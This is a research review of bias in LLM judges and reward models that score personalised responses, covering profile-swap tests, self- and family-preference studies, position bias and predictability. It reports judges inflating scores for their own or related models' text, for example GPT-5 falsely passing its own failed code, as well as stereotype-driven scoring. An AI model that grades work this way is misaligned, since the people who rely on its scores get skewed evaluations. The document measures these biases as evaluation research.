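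Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out in an overall bias score. One Skywork 8B model chose the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and 40% of those about religion, but its rate across all pairs was 51%, which looks neutral. Such a model might score a stereotypical response too highly for a woman who wants something else, and a researcher couldn't tell this from a high RewardBench rank.

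### Rescoring under another user's profile

To find out whether a scorer uses the profile at all, a researcher can keep the responses fixed and rescore them under another user's profile. Suppose a judge gives these scores:

| Response | With Ana's profile | With Ben's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 8 | 5 |
| Plan | 6 | 9 |

The matching pairs' scores total 8 + 9 = 17 and the swapped pairs' total 5 + 6 = 11, a difference of 6, or 3 points per response. If the plan were better written and gained a point under both profiles, both totals would rise by 1 and the difference would stay the same. It would also stay the same if one profile made the judge more generous to every response. If each response had the same score under both profiles, the difference would be zero, however high the scores were.

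A positive difference shows that the profile affected the scores, but not that the scores reflect the user's preferences. The judge could have applied a stereotype about Ana's age, for example. Only her own choices can show whether the scores changed in the right direction. He and colleagues checked this by giving their judge another annotator's examples, and found that it predicted the target annotator's choices less accurately.

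*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares how well automated evaluators reproduce real users' feedback with and without a user profile. The data come from a Chinese AI assistant, and each profile contains seven broad facts, such as age group, region and how heavily the person uses AI. Better results with the profile suggest that it helped, and rescoring with another user's profile can then show whether the profile has to match the user.

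*LUNAR* (2026) has the judge imagine the swap, which takes less work than rescoring. Its prompt tells the judge to imagine the response with another person's data in it, and to give a well-organised but generic response at most 2 points out of 5 for depth of personalisation. The result then depends on how well the judge imagines the swap, whereas rescoring measures the effect directly.

The choice of the other user matters too, because a random person's history usually covers different topics. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a classifier that uses a reader's history to sort news articles into categories, but the same problem would arise with a judge or a reward model. The classifier's accuracy was 79.4% with the reader's own history and 69.2% with a random reader's. Most of this gap seems to reflect topic rather than anything more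 specific to the reader, because a list of the categories in each history, with no article text, reproduced 86% of it. The gap shrank to 0.9 points when the replacement history was built from other readers' articles, matched for category and similar in content.

The random history also made the model perform worse than no history at all. A version trained without any history reached 77.1%, so the reader's own history added only 2.3 points, not the 10 that the random swap suggested. A researcher testing a scorer should therefore include a condition with no profile, and choose a second user with similar interests but different preferences. Ben is a good match for Ana because he also wants to learn the piano. Comparing her with someone who had only ever asked about tax law would make the judge look more sensitive to her tastes than it is.

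## Measuring a judge's preference for its own model family

Researchers can measure a judge's preference for its own model family by having different judges score the same responses, much as they can test the effect of the user by rescoring a response under another user's profile. Simply counting how often a judge picks its own family's responses is misleading, because that family may have written the better ones. The evidence on family preference comes from general chat and tasks such as maths, code and image captions, not from personalised responses.

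### When a judge is right to pick its own text

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where answers can be checked for correctness. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The judges that solved more problems also picked their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82.

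To find out how often those choices were justified, Chen and colleagues looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On maths, when Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still picked it 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 such pairs, and it picks its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40. Then it is right in 960 of the 994 pairs where it picks its own answer, or 96.6%, even though it also picks its own answer in 85% of the pairs where that answer is wrong. Counting how often it picks its own answer would mix the 960 justified choices with the 34 unjustified ones.

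Even the unjustified choices may not be favouritism, because a model that got a maths problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own inferior response with an inferior response from another model. On open-ended requests, where three other language models had decided which response was better, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior responses an average 37.6% chance of winning, 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior responses. Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior responses a 43.5% chance, 22.9 points more than it gave other models'. With this control, about half of the earlier findings that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

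Both studies concern self-preference, but counting a judge's votes for its own model family has the same problem. Most chatbot requests have no answer key to show which votes were justified.

### Four families judging one another

Awuni and colleagues designed their study to separate family preference from quality without an answer key. They used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 from Google, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. Each family supplied one response to each of 194 English prompts from three standard collections of chatbot tasks. A judge from each family then compared every pair of responses to the same prompt in both orders. Four families form six pairs, so the judges made 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

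Each family had a larger and a smaller model, and the main results come from the larger judges. No judge scored its own text, which rules out self-preference. Awuni and colleagues dropped a fifth family, Falcon, because its judge called 88.5% of comparisons a tie. They had set the rules for exclusion before calculating any preferences.

The judge sees each pair of responses twice, once in each order. A response gets 1 point when the judge picks it, 0 when the judge picks the other one and 0.5 for a tie, and its score is the average over the two orders. For example, a Qwen response scores 1 if the judge picks it in both orders, but both responses score 0.5 if the judge picks whichever comes first. A judge's support for a family is that family's average score over all prompts and opponents.

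### Two ways to compare support

The obvious way to measure family preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family's responses with its support for the other three families' responses. Another way is to compare how much support one family's responses get from their own family's judge and from the other judges. The two methods give very different results on the same data.

| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's support for other families | Difference within the judge | Other judges' support for it | Difference between judges |
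|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | +0.057 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | +0.056 | 0.509 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

(The third column follows from the second, because each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2. Llama's last figure reflects rounding.)

Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks neutral when each judge is considered alone, but a comparison between judges shows that both families get exactly the same extra support, or lift, from their own judge.

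The reason becomes clear when support is split into parts. Let P(j, c) be the support that judge j gives to candidate family c. Awuni and colleagues write it as

P(j, c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + γ(j, c)

Here μ is the overall mean score, a(j) is how far judge j's average score is from that mean, b(c) is how much better or worse than average family c scores across all four judges, and γ(j, c) is the remaining effect specific to judge j and family c. Each comparison splits exactly one point between two candidates, so every judge's average score is 0.5, as is the overall mean, and a(j) is zero. The b terms sum to zero over the four families, and the γ terms sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate family.

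For family f and its own judge, support is therefore 0.5 + b(f) + γ(f, f). Since the b and γ terms for the other three families must cancel these two, the judge's average support for those families is 0.5 − [b(f) + γ(f, f)]/3. Subtracting gives

difference within the judge = 4/3 · [b(f) + γ(f, f)]

The other three judges' average support for family f is 0.5 + b(f) − γ(f, f)/3. The quality term b(f) now appears on both sides and cancels:

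difference between judges = 4/3 · γ(f, f)

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally, with a γ of 0.057 for both, but their within-judge differences are not equal because Qwen's responses were popular with every judge and Yi's were unpopular. Qwen's average support from all four judges is 0.563, so b is 0.063 and the within-judge difference is 4/3 · (0.063 + 0.057) = 0.160. Yi's average support is 0.440, so b is −0.060 and the difference is 4/3 · (−0.060 + 0.057) = −0.004.

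Awuni and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the data within each prompt, which removed any link between the judge's family and the response's family. The difference within the judge still averaged +0.084 for Qwen and −0.080 for Yi. A researcher using that method would therefore report a bias for Qwen even if there were none.

The average over all four families is 6.7 points with either method, because the b terms add up to zero. The choice of method does change which families look biased.

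*The Judge Is Not Impartial* similarly compares a judge's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer.

### How solid the 6.7 points are

Model families received average support of 55.1% from their own judge and 48.3% from the other judges. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 5.3 to 8.4 points, and the difference is also statistically significant for each family individually.

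The lift varies a good deal with the set-up, though. Without the Qwen judge, it falls to 3.7 points. On WildBench, which is drawn from real users' requests, it is 3.9 points, compared with 7.7 on the other two collections. Awuni and colleagues also tried 72 combinations of prompts, judge sizes and ways of handling ties. The lift was positive in all of them but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

Repeating the judging with the smaller models, at full numerical precision instead of in compressed form, gave 6.6 points. This result may include self-preference, which makes it less reassuring. The responses were the same as before, and if the larger judges never scored their own text, the smaller models had presumably written it, so the smaller judges would have been scoring their own responses.

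Comparing judges removes the effect of the responses' average quality, but not the effect of differences in how well the judges can tell good responses from bad ones. If Yi's judge had chosen at random, it would have given every family 0.5, including Yi. The other judges gave Yi 0.421, so Yi would have shown a lift of 7.9 points without any favouritism, slightly more than the measured 7.6.

Yi's judge named the same winner in both orders for nearly half the pairs, so it was not choosing at random, but random choices could still account for some of its lift. Qwen's lift could be partly due to the opposite effect, because its judge was the most consistent of the four and a more discerning judge would pick the strongest family more often. Gemma provides better evidence of own-family preference, because the other judges rated its responses below average and its own judge rated them above average.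 A difference in discernment alone can't produce that result.

*Play Favorites*, which studied chatbot answers and summaries, addresses this problem with human ratings. Its regression predicts a judge's score for a response from the human score, and separately estimates how lenient each judge is and how closely the judge follows the human scores. Further terms measure self-preference and family preference. The drawback is that three trained people had to rate each of 5,364 responses.

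Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, measure this bias without human ratings. They rescale each judge's scores to the same mean and spread, then compare judges on the same model's text. When they tested image captions by 12 models, every model scored its own captions higher than the judges did on average.

### The check against human labels

Awuni and colleagues collected human labels from three researchers, who compared 400 pairs of responses without knowing which models had written them. One researcher was excluded for careless labelling, under rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, and their Cohen's kappa of 0.48 indicates only moderate agreement.

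Awuni and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts support from whether the judge and the response share a family. On the labelled pairs, the coefficient for sharing a family was 0.370, raising the odds of support by about 45%. Adding the human verdict barely changed the coefficient, to 0.382. They take this as evidence that quality doesn't explain the effect, but acknowledge that the labels are noisy.

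But the check could hardly have come out any other way, because all four judges scored every labelled pair. Each response was scored by one judge from its own family and three from other families, whether or not the human raters liked it. The human verdict is therefore unrelated to whether judge and response share a family, and adding an unrelated variable to a regression changes the coefficient very little. The same applies to the controls for a family's overall strength and a response's length, since having every judge score every pair had already dealt with these differences.

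The labels would be more useful for checking who was right when a family's own judge disagreed with the other judges. Researchers could count how often people sided with each on those pairs. If people usually agreed with the family's own judge, its extra support for its own family would look more like good judgment than bias. With only 266 agreed labels, the estimate might not be very precise.

### Predictable text

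Judges may prefer their own family's responses because they favour text they could easily have written themselves. To test this, Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each token in the first 400 characters of every response. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for text from other families. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%, so the judge's own family's text was more predictable to it.

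Adding this measure of predictability to the regression reduced the coefficient for sharing a family from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. The predictability of a response also strongly predicted support. Unlike the human verdict, predictability differs from judge to judge for the same response, so controlling for it could change the result. The remaining family effect was still statistically significant.

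Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. In this type of regression, adding a variable can change the other coefficients even if that variable isn't part of the cause. Another factor, such as similar training data, could also make a text both easier to predict and more highly rated. And familiar text may have qualities that the judge is right to value. A proper test would vary how predictable responses are while keeping their quality the same.

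### When the order decides the winner

Awuni and colleagues report a 55.4% rate of position reversal, averaged over four judges whose rates differed widely. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen's judge, 47.3% for Llama's, 53.4% for Yi's and 78.8% for Gemma's.

Random inconsistency can't explain rates above 50%. Suppose a judge prefers one response and picks it with probability p each time, independently of the order. It names different winners if it picks that response the first time and not the second, or the reverse, so the probability of a reversal is

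p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 18% when p is 0.9 and 42% when p is 0.7. It peaks at 50% when p is 0.5, meaning the judge is guessing. If p varies from pair to pair, the average still can't exceed 50%.

A judge with a position bias can reverse its verdict more than 50% of the time when the order of the responses is swapped. If it picks the first response with probability q, regardless of content, it names different winners when it picks the same position both times, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Under this assumption, Gemma's reversal rate of 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88, and Yi's rate to a q of about 0.63. The rates for Qwen and Llama are below 50%, so they could reflect random inconsistency, a mild position bias or both.

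Averaging the two orders stops position bias from favouring any family, because each response scores 0.5 if the judge's choice changes when the order is swapped. But averaging also hides a family preference that is weaker than the position bias. If a Gemma judge slightly prefers a Gemma response but prefers the first position even more, it will choose whichever response comes first, and the pair will count as a draw.

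This could hide a much higher score for Gemma's responses on the pairs where its judge did not reverse its verdict. If the judge reversed on 78.8% of the pairs that included a Gemma response, as it did overall, those pairs contributed exactly 0.5 each. Gemma's responses must then have averaged about 0.70 on the remaining pairs to bring their overall average up to 0.543.

Across all four judges, the lift is 21.1 points on pairs without a reversal, about three times the main figure. Awuni and colleagues don't present this as the true size of family preference, because the judges' verdicts determined which pairs were left, and many more of those pairs came from Qwen's judge than from Gemma's.

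Reversals this frequent are unusual. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured reversals in 16 judges and found median rates of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B, which is closely related to the Llama judge that reversed on 47.3% of pairs, reversed on only 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even a Qwen3 model with just 1.7 billion parameters reversed on 32% of pairs from another test set. Some of the gap may come from differences between the pairs, since judges reverse less often when one response is clearly better. Compressing the judges may also have made them less stable.

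Newer judges are also less sensitive to the order of the responses. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order and counted how many verdicts changed, then subtracted the changes that also occurred when they repeated the same prompt. The swap changed 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and at most 6 for each of five LLM judges from 2026.

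All the judges in Awuni and colleagues' study date from 2024, so their reversal rates are weak evidence about current models. Their family lifts may not apply to current models either, and the study included no closed models, such as GPT or Claude. If a newer judge had the same underlying preference but reversed less often, averaging would hide less of it and the measured lift would be larger.

### How much the choice of judges matters

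Awuni and colleagues tested whether family preference could change the outcome of an evaluation by comparing different panels with a balanced panel that had a judge from each of the four families. When one judge on the panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from the balanced panel's. The share was 22.1% for the Qwen judge alone and 58.3% for the Gemma judge alone.

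Family preference doesn't account for all of this. The Gemma judge's high figure mostly reflects its tendency to pick the first response. Any change to a panel will also alter some close results, and removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of them. The 18.5% is therefore better as evidence that results depend on the choice of judges than as a measure of family preference. The balanced panel isn't a standard of correctness either. It matched only 57.1% of the verdicts that human raters agreed on, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict.

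Even a few points can matter when systems are close. In the top ten of one AlpacaEval leaderboard, the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points. Awuni and colleagues offer this only as a rough comparison of scale, because leaderboard win rates and a judge's support for its own family are different quantities.

Researchers could use the same design for personalised responses by giving every judge the same user profile. They would also need the users' choices, because a lift can't show which judge is right. If users usually agreed with the judge from the response's family, correcting for that judge's extra support would be a mistake.

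## How large family preference is and what causes it

Awuni and colleagues estimate family preference at 6.7 points, but other estimates range from slightly negative to very large. Only one of them, from *MemoryCD*, concerns personalised responses. Many of the studies measure only self-preference, which is at best an indirect guide to how a judge scores other models in its family.

### Estimates based on human ratings

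*Play Favorites* had nine judges from the Claude, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral families score one another's responses to 596 prompts. After adjusting for human ratings, it found that Claude and GPT judges gave extra points to other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The two GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own text. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own text, especially for faithfulness to the source.

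The effects were small. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and self-preference was about 0.02. But the scores of two leading models can easily differ by that little.

The method depends on how well the human ratings capture quality. If raters missed some of what makes GPT-4o's responses good, a GPT-4o judge that correctly scored those responses higher would look biased. The raters' agreement was only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that allows more than two raters. However, the results were similar when scores from a third model family replaced the human ratings, so noise in the human ratings probably doesn't fully explain the apparent bias.

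Noisy human votes are a bigger problem for the often-quoted estimate in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024), which is based on Chatbot Arena votes on pairs that included the judge's own response. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues treat this gap of 52 percentage points as self-preference.

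A judge with no self-preference could produce a gap this large. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and voters pick the worse response 10% of the time. GPT-4 then gets 855 + 5 = 860 votes and the other models get 95 + 45 = 140. A judge that is always right agrees with 855 of the 860 votes for GPT-4 (99%) but only 45 of the other 140 (32%), a gap of 67 points. In the real data, voters chose GPT-4 in 88% of the pairs, close to the 86% in this example.

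Perhaps one in ten voters had unusual tastes, rather than being careless. GPT-4 would then have failed to predict what they wanted, but it might have failed just as often if another model had written the more popular response.

### Estimates based on other judges

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced human ratings with the majority verdict of a panel of three models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It measured self-preference as a model's win rate according to its own verdicts minus its win rate according to the panel. On 100 test pairs, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

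One study paired Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes with Llama 3.1 70B on general instructions. The smallest model (0.5B) overestimated its own win rate by 41.7 points, and the 14B model by only 2.1. The 72B model slightly underestimated its win rate, at 52.3% compared with the panel's 54.5%.

The small models may not be more biased, though, because guessing can look like favouritism, as it could for Yi's judge. If the 0.5B model deserved to win 5% of its comparisons but guessed, it would pick itself about half the time and overestimate its win rate by 45 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also suspect that larger models do better because they are more capable judges.

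In a study of image captions, Koyama and colleagues also looked at preference between related models. Four models built on Qwen gave one another 12 scores, 9 of which were above average after rescaling. This is weak evidence, because 12 coin tosses would produce at least 9 heads about 7% of the time. Another group of four among the study's 12 models had even more above-average scores.

In at least one study, a judge scored its own family lower than other judges did. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models wrote feedback on stories, and larger models compared the feedback. Qwen 72B gave the Qwen feedback a win rate 2.78 points lower than the other judges did. Awuni and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between judges and found the opposite, with Qwen scoring its own family 7.6 points higher.

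### Preference when judges score by rubric

Researchers often score personalised responses against a user rubric. The closest evidence on family preference in this kind of scoring is *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), although none of its criteria described what a particular user wanted. In the study, 12 models from five families answered the same prompts and then judged all the answers, one criterion at a time, with a yes or a no.

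On two of the three test sets, a program can check every verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each test the code must pass served as a criterion.

Pombal and colleagues measured how often a judge passed an answer on criteria the answer had failed. They divided the judge's rate of these false passes for its own answers, or for answers from its model family, by its rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no preference.

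Suppose Ana's rubric asks for music that works on a small keyboard, and a Qwen response and a Llama response both recommend pieces that need a full-sized one. If a Llama judge with a family ratio of 1.2 wrongly passes the Qwen response 20% of the time, it would wrongly pass the Llama response 24% of the time. If the Llama response fails 4 criteria in 10, those 4 extra percentage points on each failed criterion would raise its overall score by 1.6 points out of 100 on average.

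On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1 for their own answers, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant. The table gives the reported ratios on the other two sets for one large judge from each family.

| Judge | Code: own answers | Code: family's answers | Medical: own answers | Medical: family's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
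| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The family ratios appear to contain an error. GPT-5's only relative in the study was gpt-oss-120b, so its family ratio should equal its ratio for that model. On code, GPT-5's ratio for its own answers is 20.15, and Pombal and colleagues report separately that it falsely passed its own code 5.49 times as often as gpt-oss-120b's. Its family ratio should therefore be 20.15/5.49, or about 3.67, but the reported figure is 11.91. That is the average of 20.15 and 3.67, so the family ratio seems to include the judge's own answers, although Pombal and colleagues say they left those out. The medical results fit the same explanation, and GPT-5's family ratio there would fall from 1.37 to about 1.22. If all the family ratios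 have this error, 11 of the 12 judges would still be above 1 on code after correction, some only slightly.

GPT-5's ratio for its own code is 20 partly because it was strict with other models. It wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failed tests and 1.9% of those failed by unrelated models. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed about 96% of unrelated models' failures on IFEval, so its ratio would have been only 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own failures. A judge with a large ratio is therefore not necessarily less reliable than one with a small ratio.

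A strong model's bugs may also be harder for any judge to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own code 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Using only shared failures makes the tests equally difficult, but the bugs may still differ in difficulty, since one program can fail a test for an obvious reason and another for a subtle one.

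The medical answers come from HealthBench, which has 48,562 human-written criteria, many of them open to interpretation. No program can check these, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five large models, one from each family. A judge looks fairer than it is when a model from its own family votes. When no GPT model voted, gpt-oss-120b's ratio for its own answers rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

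Pombal and colleagues also measured the effect on overall HealthBench scores, after subtracting each judge's average leniency. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100, but it scored gpt-oss-120b 1.5 points too low. Gemma 3 4B favoured its whole family, adding 10.9 points to its own score and 8.5 and 5.8 points to those of the two larger Gemma models. Only 7 of the 12 judges favoured themselves on this measure, though Pombal and colleagues describe a clear pattern of judges doing so.

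Self-preference was no stronger for criteria about context awareness, which are probably the closest to personal fit, than for criteria about accuracy. It was stronger in conversations on HealthBench's communication theme, where the odds of a false pass for the judge's own answer were 6.5 times higher, but the confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 38. Criteria that describe something undesirable, such as being too long, raised these odds by only 8%.

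On IFEval, judges showed much more self-preference when they compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria. Asking a judge whether each response meets Ana's stated needs may therefore be safer than asking which response suits her better. Asking about all the criteria at once also led to slightly less self-preference than asking about them separately. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't reduce self-preference.

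### Where the results conflict

The same model family can look biased in one study and neutral in another. Differences in how the studies controlled for quality explain some of these conflicts, but not all. The ratios in the table are the family ratios that Pombal and colleagues reported.

| Judges | Evidence of preference | Evidence against it | Does the quality control explain the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
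| Qwen | Awuni and colleagues: +7.6 points in general chat | *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*: −2.8 points | No. Both compared Qwen's judge with other judges |
| Llama | Awuni and colleagues: +3.4 points in general chat. Pombal and colleagues: 1.20 on code | *Play Favorites*: no family preference. Pombal and colleagues: 0.72 to 0.78 on medical answers | Perhaps between studies, but probably not within Pombal and colleagues' study |
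| Claude | *Play Favorites*: extra points for family. Pombal and colleagues: 1.62 to 1.70 on code | Pombal and colleagues: 0.89 to 0.91 on medical answers | Probably not |
| Large judges scoring their own text | Wataoka and colleagues: 52 points for GPT-4 | *Beyond the Surface*: −2 to 5 points for Qwen-based judges of 14B or more | Largely. Disagreement among voters inflates the GPT-4 figure |

The medical results for Llama and Claude are the most puzzling. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had a vote in the reference, which could have hidden a preference for their own answers. But removing Llama models from the vote only changed Maverick's ratio for its own answers from 0.71 to 0.70, and removing Claude models only changed Sonnet's from 0.93 to 0.94. Comparing each judge's answers only with others of similar overall quality also made little difference to either ratio. The task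 therefore seems to affect family preference, so a preference measured on code or chat can't be assumed to hold for other tasks, including personalised responses.

### A test on personalised responses

*MemoryCD* (2026) is a benchmark for personalisation based on long records of a user's activity. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored the models' texts from 1 to 10 by comparing them with what the user had written. *MemoryCD* reports that each judge tended to give higher scores to text from its own model. The differences were small, but large enough to change the rankings.

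This suggests that the problem extends to personalised responses. But scores for the same text varied from run to run, even at settings meant to limit randomness, so some of the small differences may be noise. *MemoryCD* describes the preference in one place as favouring the judge's own model and in another as favouring its model family, so the two are hard to separate. It also uses similarity to the user's own writing as its standard, rather than the user's choice.

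### Does the judge recognise the author?

One proposed cause of self-preference is that a judge can recognise its own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on news summaries. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. As a model became better at recognising its own summaries, its preference for them grew stronger.

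Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same trend line, so the link between recognition and preference isn't limited to models trained for recognition. But recognition training also made models more confident in their choices generally, which would make both scores more extreme and could account for some of the correlation. Panickssery and colleagues also had no human ratings to show which summaries were better.

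In another experiment, the researchers labelled each summary with the name of the model that wrote it, then swapped the labels. On one of two news datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary that carried their own name. There was no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2. So naming the author can change a verdict, but a judge doesn't normally see the author's name.

Pombal and colleagues found a similar link in rubric scoring. On code, nine open-weight judges had an average ratio of 1.88 for answers they identified as their own and 0.72 for their own answers they failed to identify. On medical answers, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78.

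Self-recognition is less convincing as an explanation of family preference. A judge would have to mistake text from a model in the same family for its own, or at least find it harder to tell apart from its own than text from an unrelated model. Yet GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from GPT-3.5's about as easily as from Llama 2's.

### Does the judge favour predictable text?

Predictability could explain family preference, because models with similar training tend to predict each other's text well. Researchers usually measure predictability with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to each token. Awuni and colleagues found that adding predictability to their regression more than halved the family effect, but this doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

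Wataoka and colleagues compared verdicts on Arena pairs with similar differences in perplexity. Most judges favoured low-perplexity (more predictable) text more than human voters did. For a given difference in perplexity, most also picked their own text about as often as another model's, so authorship seemed to add little to the effect of predictability. But the test left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest apparent self-preference, and GPT-3.5, because the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity weren't available for them. The main results come from older, fairly weak models, although several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low-perplexity text more than people did.

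Pombal and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggest that predictability doesn't explain all the self-preference on code. They divided answers into four groups by perplexity and compared the judge's own answers with others in the same group. For code, the ratio in the most predictable group was still 1.48. However, the groups were wide, so the judge's own answers could still have been more predictable than the others in that group.

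Style also seems to matter. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the responses of two Llama base models in the same lively style. The 8B model's overestimate of its own win rate fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70B model's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Rewriting makes the author harder to recognise and the text less typical of that author, and either change could explain the drop.

A preference for predictable text could also lead judges to underrate personalised responses, because a response written for somebody with unusual needs is probably harder to predict than standard advice. A judge might then mark down the songs response, whichever family wrote it, because few piano courses begin that way.

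### Do related models make the same mistakes?

Goel and colleagues (2025) propose in *Great Models Think Alike* that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. A judge that treats a false claim as true won't mark down another model for making it. This can happen even if the judge can't identify the author and the text isn't especially predictable to it.

Some of Pombal and colleagues' figures fit this idea. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-120b wrongly passed 20% of its own failed tests but at least 30% of GPT-5's. A judge that favoured its own text should wrongly pass more of its own. GPT-5's bugs may have been of a kind that both models overlook, or they may have been harder for any judge to find.

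Judges from different families also share mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model's answer had failed, so any pass verdict from a judge was an error. The five largest judges agreed more than expected by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on code. Shared mistakes could explain family preference only if models in the same family shared more of them than unrelated models do, and these figures don't measure that.

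Shared mistakes are harder to define when the criterion is taste. A Llama judge and a Llama chatbot might both favour structured courses for adult beginners. Ben wants a structured course, so favouring one is a mistake only for users like Ana, who don't.

### Does shared training data matter?

Models can also resemble each other because one was trained on text the other generated. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), cited by Pombal and colleagues, found that a judge can favour models trained on data it generated. This can happen even when the two models come from different developers, so choosing a judge from another family doesn't rule it out.

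In Koyama and colleagues' study of captions, LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models by 1.3 and 1.4 standard deviations. One of them reuses a component and some of the training data from LLaVA-1.5, so shared training is a plausible cause. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, also strongly favoured each other. Nobody outside those companies can tell whether the two models learned from the same data, so shared training may or may not explain their preference.

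*Beyond the Surface* reports an experiment in which training two different kinds of model on the same data reduced the self-preference of both. This would be expected if a judge favours text that resembles its own training data, because the shared data would make the two models' responses more alike and so weaken each judge's preference for its own.

Personalisation researchers often use one language model to write training data for another, so family preference could easily affect their results. For example, P-GenRM learned partly from OpenAI's o3, and OpenAI's GPT-4o helped to rate the 8B model trained with P-GenRM. GPT-4o's ratings may have been fair, but a researcher who checked only the 8B model's family would miss its connection to OpenAI.

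### When favouring one's own family is correct

A judge may also prefer its own family's text because that text is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that strong judges were mostly right to pick their own maths answers. The same could be true when a judge picks answers from other models in its family, since a model that can solve a problem is better able to recognise a correct solution.

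This is a good objection to studies that only count votes, but it doesn't explain GPT-5's false passes on code, because those answers had definitely failed the test.

For matters of taste, researchers have no reference answers to separate justified support from favouritism. A majority vote by other judges or outside raters mostly measures what people in general would like. Suppose a Qwen judge correctly predicts that Ana wants the songs, which a Qwen model wrote, while all the other judges and raters vote for the plan. The majority standard would count the Qwen judge as biased, even though only its vote matched what Ana wanted.

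Ana's own choice would settle that case, but a few choices can't show whether the judge is generally right about her. It takes about 200 disagreements between the Qwen judge and the other judges to tell reliably whether she sides with the Qwen judge 60% of the time or only half the time. The median Arena user in PersonalRewardBench has only seven labelled pairs.

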